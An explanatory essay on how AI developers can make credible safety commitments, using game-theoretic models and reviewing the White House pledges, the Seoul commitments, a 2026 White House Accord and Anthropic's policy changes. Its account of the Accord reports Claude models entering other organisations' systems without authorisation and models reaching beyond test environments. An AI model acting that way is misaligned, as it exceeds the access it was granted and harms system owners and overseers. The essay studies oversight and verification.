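# Credible commitments by AI developers: how companies can show that they keep agreed safety norms

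## What makes a promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it or has made breaking it impossible. The idea grew out of Cold War strategy. After 1945 the United States took on security commitments around the world, and it had to convince others that it would go to war over them. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how, in the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to argue that a state gains credibility by giving up its freedom to back out.

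Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promise to test their models, to pause if the risks grow too high, and to avoid some kinds of research. Some publish a safety framework, a policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most of the conduct these promises cover takes place on a company's own computers and in front of its own staff, so regulators, customers and competitors have little evidence beyond the company's word that it keeps them.

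### The commitment problem

Two hypothetical rivals, Alder and Birch, could each soon train a model that neither yet knows how to make safe. They agree to wait until they have finished the safety work. If both wait, each earns $1 billion. If both rush, accidents and public anger reduce profits, and each earns $500 million. If one rushes in secret while the other waits, the one that rushes earns $1.4 billion and the other earns $300 million.

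Both companies prefer waiting together to rushing together. But Alder earns more by rushing whatever Birch does, $400 million more if Birch waits and $200 million more if Birch rushes. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both rush, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait doesn't change the outcome, since a company that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

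Alder's promise is hard to believe largely because Alder could break it in secret. If Birch could see at once that Alder had started, Birch would start too, and Alder would earn $500 million instead of $1.4 billion, so Alder would do better to wait. A conditional commitment works the same way. It is a promise that binds only if a stated event occurs or if others make the same promise. An honest company that promises to wait as long as its rival waits won't fall behind, provided that each can tell what the other is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips on which a party could lock in a rule on condition that the other party does the same.

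### When keeping the promise pays

Alder's decision comes down to three quantities. G is what the company gains by breaking its promise. L is what it loses if the breach comes to light: cancelled contracts, fines, departing staff, a rival that stops holding back. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the breach becomes known to those who can respond. A company that breaks its promise can expect G − pL on average, and a company that keeps it gains and loses nothing. So the promise holds when

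G < p × L

If Alder gains $400 million by cheating (G) and loses $1 billion if caught (L), the chance of detection (p) must exceed 40% for cheating to lose money on average. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is $300 million, so cheating still leaves Alder $100 million ahead on average. At 50%, the expected loss is $500 million, so cheating costs Alder $100 million on average.

The required p rises with G. If the secret head start were worth $800 million, p would have to exceed 80%. Once G passes $1 billion, no amount of monitoring is enough, because p cannot exceed 100%, and only a larger loss would help. A promise that a company made when the model was worth little can therefore stop being credible as the model becomes more valuable, even if the company's intentions stay the same.

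In the formula, p counts only breaches that reach someone able to act. If staff would notice four breaches in five but only half of those would become known outside the company, p is 40%, which is exactly Alder's threshold. The formula also holds only if honest companies are never punished by mistake. If they are punished with probability q, honesty carries an expected loss too, and the condition becomes G < (p − q) × L. A monitoring scheme that wrongly condemns one honest company in ten would raise Alder's threshold from 40% to 50%.

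Contracts and reputation are the usual ways to penalize a broken promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) collects the standard reasons why both fall short: contracts leave cases unspecified and cost money to enforce, while reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and the parties are patient. In AI, patience may be scarcer than accurate monitoring. A company that expects the decisive part of the race to end within two years has little reason to fear a bad reputation in five years.

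### Telling the sincere from the insincere

Outsiders rarely know a company's G or L, so they have to guess what sort of company they are dealing with. A costly signal can help them. This is an action that shows intent because it costs a sincere actor less than the benefit of sending it, but costs an insincere actor more than that benefit.

Suppose that a reputation for safety brings in $100 million of business, and that a company can earn it by undergoing an outside audit that costs $20 million. A sincere company gains $80 million. An insincere company pays the same $20 million and also runs a 50% risk that the auditors expose something that costs it $300 million. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.5 × 300 = $170 million, which is $70 million more than the reputation is worth. An insincere company would therefore decline the audit, so outsiders can treat accepting one as evidence of sincerity.

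Both companies pay the fee, so only the risk of exposure separates them. With these figures, that risk has to be above roughly 27%. If a lenient auditor would catch the insincere company only one time in five, the company's expected cost is $80 million. It then signs up too, and the audit no longer shows which companies are sincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness fakeability, meaning how easily an actor can send a signal without doing what it stands for. The paper also raises the problem of drift, in which perverse incentives change what a signal means over time.

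*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, sets out two approaches. An actor can convincingly signal that it does not want to do the harmful thing, or it can change the available choices so that doing the harmful thing no longer benefits it or is no longer possible. A signal alone is not a commitment, because a company that has convinced everyone of its good intentions can still change its mind or replace its chief executive.

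### Four kinds of cost

Much of the vocabulary for signals comes from Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which describes two ways leaders convince other states that they mean what they say. Tying hands means arranging to be worse off later if one breaks the promise. For example, a leader who makes a public threat would face an angry electorate after backing down. A sunk cost is a loss one accepts now, whether or not one later keeps the promise; the usual example is mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars now tend to treat the two as alternatives, and to regard tied hands as commitment and sunk costs as signalling.

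Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the actor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the actor does. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost, of which the literature had discussed only two. The other two are installment costs, which fall due in the future regardless of conduct, and reducible costs, which fall due at the start but can be partly recovered if the actor keeps its word. Real cases mix these kinds. For example, when the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost, and the years of guarding and staffing are installment costs.

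CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, carried the scheme over to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Can the actor avoid it? | Examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
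| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | It can offset the cost over time | Investment in more interpretable models; work on standards |

Quek ran experiments to test whether audiences respond to all four kinds of cost as the theory predicts. For tied hands, sunk costs and installments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that tied hands and sunk costs both shaped how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve, as they did for the public. This evidence is about states and their resolve, so it may not apply to software companies. If it does, token spending on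 safety does almost nothing to make a company's promises more believable.

### Models that companies held back

CSET's private-sector case compares decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost, and thought that accepting this cost made the company's safety commitments more credible because it showed that Anthropic would stay out of the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document on the model's risks and what the developer had done about them. CSET judged the card a less successful signal of commitment to safety than Anthropic's delay.

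The signalling condition helps explain the difference. Writing a system card costs little compared with training a model, and an insincere company could write one too. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT, and CSET observes that several signals from one sender can contradict each other.

Yet the Claude delay did not bind Anthropic to anything afterwards. Quek distinguishes installments that an actor cannot escape from those it can stop, and argues that the second kind may need tied hands to support it. Withholding a product is the second kind, because the company can release it at any time. In a LessWrong thread on a later model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of the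 field at its release. This is one person's report of a private exchange, but it fits the public record of the delay, which was a single decision rather than a rule.

Two other cases show how much a promise's credibility depends on what the company gives up. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, calls this theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Any company, sincere or not, could have done the same. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, which Bau thinks made the case for self-restraint much clearer. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that internal company documents described the model as Anthropic's most capable yet. Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that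 defenders could prepare for the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic seems to have made a real sacrifice, but a company that cared only about lawsuits might also have kept such a model off the market, so the decision is weaker evidence of its motives than the size of the sacrifice suggests.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Compliance and signalling both depend on whether outsiders can find out what a company has done. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) centres on the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. The report drew on researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes. The typical promises the report lists include following a stated protocol for the use of data and, broadly, acting in line with society's interests. An auditor with access could catch a company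 breaking the data protocol, but nobody could establish that it had broken the promise about society's interests, because the wording rules out almost nothing. In the terms used above, p is close to zero for a vague promise however many inspectors a company lets in.

The report uses a method from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers split a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. It makes ten recommendations. Some concern institutions, such as researching third-party auditing, rewarding people who find flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Others concern software, such as audit trails, or hardware, such as precisely measuring the computing power a project uses.

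Competition is part of the motive for verification. Brundage and colleagues open by asking, among other questions, how a developer can verify that its competitors follow best practices and do not cut corners. They compare the situation with arms control, where no outside power enforces a treaty and states rely on reciprocity. A state that cannot verify compliance may assume that others are cheating and begin to cheat as well. Alder and Birch face the same problem on a smaller scale. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified. Even with perfect verification, governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest, because detecting a violation does little if it has no consequences.

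In October 2024 Brundage returned to the problem with a narrower aim in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He thought verifiability was sometimes too high a bar, and wanted evidence specifically that a system or an organisation poses no significant danger to third parties. Under his definition, outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe through accident or lax security, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it plans no deliberate harm, and that any change of plan would become visible early enough for others to act. The last requirement is the most demanding because it concerns future as well as present conduct.

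Brundage gives two reasons why it is hard to verify that AI developers keep their promises. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends, and proving good conduct may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Verification can fail even for cars, a much narrower technology, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. Brundage is hopeful because rival states have accepted on-site inspections at nuclear weapons facilities, and because chemical factories are routinely inspected while their intellectual property is protected.

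He proposes a programme in five parts:

- define what information would show benignness without giving away too much;
- govern computing power well enough to rule out large secret projects;
- combine existing methods of verification with new ones, including rewards for whistleblowers worldwide;
- fund research that makes these steps easier;
- run prominent trials, on the model of the experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

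When he wrote this, he thought no pre-deployment testing in the industry had come near his standard. His case for urgency rests on the commitment problem: "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so." He concedes that decisive proof of benignness may require giving up flexibility, which some parties will refuse to do.

### A model of voluntary pledges in a race

If outsiders could catch and punish violators, the rules could bind everyone or only the companies that choose to sign. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this choice with a mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

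Two developers race for an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit and hold its speed at 1, or skips them at no cost and moves faster, at a speed of 1.5 in the main example. The two split an income of 4 units per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. A developer that skipped precautions loses everything with probability r, the risk of disaster.

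When the risk r is 60%, two careful developers earn an average of 51 units each per round, and two reckless ones earn about 31 each. If a reckless developer meets a careful one, the reckless one earns about 61 and the careful one 0.6. Both would therefore rather be careful together than reckless together, but each gains by defecting. With a speed advantage of s, this dilemma exists while r lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between about 33% and 78% when s = 1.5. Below that range both developers do better by skipping precautions, and above it careful conduct wins without help.

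Han and colleagues then let the developers offer each other a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both accept. They compare five strategies:

- sign, and take precautions if the other has signed too, but never punish anyone;
- decline to sign, and take precautions anyway;
- sign and cheat;
- decline to sign, and skip precautions openly;
- sign, take precautions if the other has signed too, and punish a partner who cheats.

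Punishment slows the cheat and, somewhat, the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats, so the punisher strategy drops out. A population of 100 developers plays these strategies in pairs, and players tend to copy those who earn more. The calculation gives the share of time that each strategy prevails.

When risk is low, developers who openly take risks prevail. In the lower part of the dilemma band, signers who punish cheats prevail, and above that, developers who are careful without signing. Without rules, reckless developers would prevail throughout the band. Blanket regulation, under which every developer that skips precautions is liable to punishment, was also tested. If punishment harms the offender greatly at little loss to the punisher, it suppresses risk-taking even where both developers would gain from taking risks. If punishment is less efficient, much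 of the dilemma remains. Voluntary pledges do better on both counts for most strengths of punishment tested, and also when an institution does the punishing.

The pledge is a conditional commitment. Signers who punish cheats also skip safety precautions when competing with anyone who declines to sign, so declining brings no head start. Developers who openly take risks escape punishment because they promised nothing, so they can still prevail when the danger is small. The arrangement weakens if punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, because some developers then sign the pledge and break it.

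How far this carries over to real companies depends on the model's assumptions, several of which are generous. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's earnings and harms nobody else. The claim that skipping precautions is collectively better at low risk therefore applies only to the two racers. If a disaster also hurt the public, society should want precautions starting at a lower level of risk. The model also covers only pledges between two parties, and pledges among many are left to later work. In an earlier model of the race without pledges, by the same researchers, the range of conditions in which careful conduct wins unaided disappears as the number of racers grows.

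The sanction is also severe. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful rival, so the cheat falls behind. Few bodies today could slow a frontier developer that much. The paper suggests that legal contracts could secure compliance, but they have the gaps and enforcement costs that *Conditional Recall* lists.

Most importantly, developers in the model can always see each other's conduct. A punisher responds to what its partner did in an earlier round, and no breach stays hidden. This is equivalent to setting p, the chance of getting caught, at 100% in the compliance condition, so a developer keeps its promise whenever it would lose more than it gains by cheating. Alder, with $400 million to gain and $1 billion to lose, would keep its promise. If its chance of getting caught were 30%, its expected loss would be only $300 million, so it would sign the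 pledge and cheat.

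## Public pledges at the White House and in Seoul

Real pledges have come with far less monitoring and punishment than the model by Han and colleagues assumes. Since 2023, AI companies have signed three prominent sets of pledges: eight promises to the Biden White House, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and an accord with President Trump in September 2026. All three are voluntary, so their credibility depends on how much each raised the chance of detection (p) and the loss that follows a breach (L).

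### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. arrange red-teaming of their models, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
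2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy of the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
7. research the risks that AI poses to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
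8. apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to it.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. The companies said they meant to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The commitments remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

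The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance from outside. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each, for a total of 480 decisions. A company earned the point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 75.6% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, and it is hard to say, for example, what would satisfy a general commitment to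 "advancing privacy".

The average score was 54% in the paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results section. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three, and nobody met all of them. (The results section puts the average at 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

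### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero without breaking its commitment. It might also have good reason for silence, because a detailed account of its defences would help a thief get past them. Some of the 11 may have had little to guard, since several signatories largely do not develop their own models.

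Security concerns don't justify complete silence, though. At least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, and as Wang and colleagues argue, this suggests the others could disclose more without becoming less safe. A company can say, for example, that it has an insider threat programme without describing how it catches people.

Silence is much stronger evidence on the fourth commitment, which concerns rewards for reporting flaws. Researchers will not respond to a reward they have never heard of, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to advertise it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34.4%. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for most of those zeros, other than that the scorers missed a document.

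High scores can mislead as well. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking and tracing AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of these companies received their points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it.

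Their figures also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did, because the companies that signed first may already have been more careful. The seven that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

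All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also how they advertise them. G in the compliance condition was therefore below zero, and the companies would have reported capabilities without promising to. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. None of the 16 met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology. In 2024 the journalist Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their promises, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as real progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting.

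The commitments raised p, the chance of detecting a breach, for only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting. About two years after the first companies signed, the study raised p somewhat for the others, though it could detect little beyond missing paperwork. The pledge carried no penalty, so L, the loss from being caught, was still only embarrassment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and fit the company's actual business, and that signatories report after, say, six months on what they have done. Such reports would address both p and the question of cause if companies also had to state what they had changed because of the pledge.

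### A deadline in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. The organisations also reaffirmed most of the 2023 White House commitments as current best practice.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets fairly demanding requirements for such a framework. A company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without precautions, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company must also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if risks exceed them. If no precaution is enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

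This leaves companies plenty of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but they should then share more with their home governments.

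The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the British government had added more signatories, bringing the total to 20. Many of the new signatories were Chinese, according to MLex (2025). The best evidence on which companies had kept their pledge comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its March edition, about a month after the deadline, and the same number in its December edition.

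Ten of the 12 companies on METR's December list were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are Magic and Nvidia. Six original signatories are missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unless METR overlooked a document, those six still had no framework ten months after the deadline, so at most ten of the original 16 can have met it.

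Some of the ten would have had a framework anyway. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, cites the Preparedness Framework that the company published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by the following March there were 12. Given that timing, the deadline probably led several companies to write down a policy. No one has shown that the 2023 commitments had as much effect.

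The companies' frameworks vary a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul promise covers both kinds of halt, but only six frameworks include conditions for both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework is mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, with less about catastrophe. xAI's framework refers to thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", wording that would be hard to violate.

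The missing frameworks offer a rare chance to examine L on its own. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so p was close to 100%. G was small, because a company that didn't publish avoided only the effort of writing the framework and the inconvenience of having others quote it later. The compliance condition then reduces to G < L, and for the companies that published nothing, L was apparently even smaller than G. A few of them might reply that they build no frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But they had still signed a promise with a deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it.

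The problem with the promise to hold back a dangerous model is p, because the company tests its models against thresholds it chose, and outsiders mostly see the results it publishes. A written framework at least gives staff, journalists and regulators something definite to compare with the company's conduct. It also gives legislators something to enforce, and California has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

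### The White House Accord

The third pledge followed several accidents over the summer. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that includes a page for signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

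The Accord has four steps but gave no dates for them. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Step | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
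| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to have the committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

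The wording lets the company set most of the standard. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the four steps almost in full. The controls have to be "robust", and both the internal team and the outside auditor check whether they are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An auditor could confirm that a weak control works as the company designed it, and the company would have kept its promise.

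The clause on hacking is firmer because it specifies a result. If a model breaks into someone else's system, the owner may notice without the developer's help, so detection does not depend entirely on the auditor. Read literally, the clause would make any further incident of the kind Anthropic reported a breach. But the Accord sets no penalty for a breach, and Tom's Hardware observed that it remained unclear how, and how quickly, the parties would deal with violations.

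According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord establishes neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and develop shared standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, each company can choose its own auditor, even a lenient one, and decide how much to show it, so an audit is weaker evidence that a company means to keep its pledge.

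### The case for self-policing, and against it

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, which he presented as the best way to balance progress with safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced a post in which Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the head of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of audit. He thought this should give people more confidence in the technology. The signatories wrote that they were committed to these measures whether or not the law required them.

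Wang and colleagues are mostly critical of voluntary rules, but they give a better argument for them than any of these. Companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, and can aim at something other than reducing their legal risk. This argument has some force here because nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like. A law passed in September 2026 might have locked in a poor method.

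Critics see the Accord as a retreat from government oversight. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The firm thought the White House had apparently gone in the other direction by endorsing self-policing amid mounting calls for regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), likewise took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

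The objections that Wang and colleagues had raised a year earlier against the 2023 commitments largely apply to the Accord too. It is better targeted, since it has six signatories instead of 16 and covers training and deploying frontier models, but it is hardly more precise about what would count as success. It also provides for no public verification, because the auditors report to the board committee and none of the four steps requires anyone to publish the results. Wang and colleagues warned that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Attaching an auditor's name to the pledge might make that illusion more convincing.

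The December meeting addressed part of this criticism. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement Semafor also described as nonbinding. Like the Seoul deadline, the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor is either met or missed. The commitment on the board committee is softer because companies promised only to aim for a date, so missing it would not break their word.

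When those reports appeared, on 3 and 4 December, all the dates were still in the future. The only information about compliance came from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, presents its contracts with outside assessors as partly fulfilling the Accord.

If the companies carry out the four steps, p should rise inside each company. An engineer who skipped a required test would have to get past an internal team and an outside auditor, and the directors who received their reports could dismiss the people responsible. This deters staff from breaking the rules without the company's knowledge. The deterrent is weaker when the company as a whole would profit from the breach, because the directors are also responsible for profits. The steps do almost nothing to solve the commitment problem between rivals, because Birch learns nothing from an auditor who reports only to Alder's board.

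As for L, one possibility the text offers beyond embarrassment is that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that expected strict legislation to follow a broken promise would have a lot to lose. But the threat has to come from people who would carry it out, and Trump had resisted calls for new AI safety rules before he signed. The first indication of how seriously the administration takes the Accord may come early in 2027. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. That puts the deadline around 1 February, the day after the last of the December deadlines, so the body could use its report to name any company that had missed them.

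## Promises to pause or slow down

Under the Seoul commitments, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution makes the risk tolerable. A company that keeps this promise could lose months of revenue and its place among the leading developers, a much greater loss than publishing a framework or hiring an auditor would cause. The promise is also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so it is now possible to compare what they promised with what they did.

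### If-then commitments

Most promises to pause are if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A commitment about such a model has four steps:

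1. The company names the capability that triggers the commitment, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise malicious people so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. The company tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model has it, the company must have two safeguards in place. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
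4. If the company cannot provide both safeguards, it does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice it would probably have to pause development earlier, when warning signs appeared.

The ideal test would give novices a model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. Volunteers can do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, or a human expert can play the part of a future model to show where novices most need help. Most often, testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These simple tests are better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it, because a model that does badly is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may still be a poor one. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer,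 with safeguards required once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, because a model can look harmless just because it was prompted badly.

People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think they will never arrive can assume that the company will pay for little more than tests. This makes the commitment easy to sign, but signing is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that thinks the tripwire is many years off gives up almost nothing.

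The early policies also differed in how firmly they bound the companies. OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below, and to continue developing only those at "high" or below. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold too early, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could keep its promise without pausing.

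### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and each level required stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

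Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. In its place are a chapter called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", a roadmap, risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

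Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the world may be no safer. The payoffs of Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical rivals, partly support this argument. If Alder waits while Birch rushes, Alder loses money and Birch's model is just as dangerous as before.

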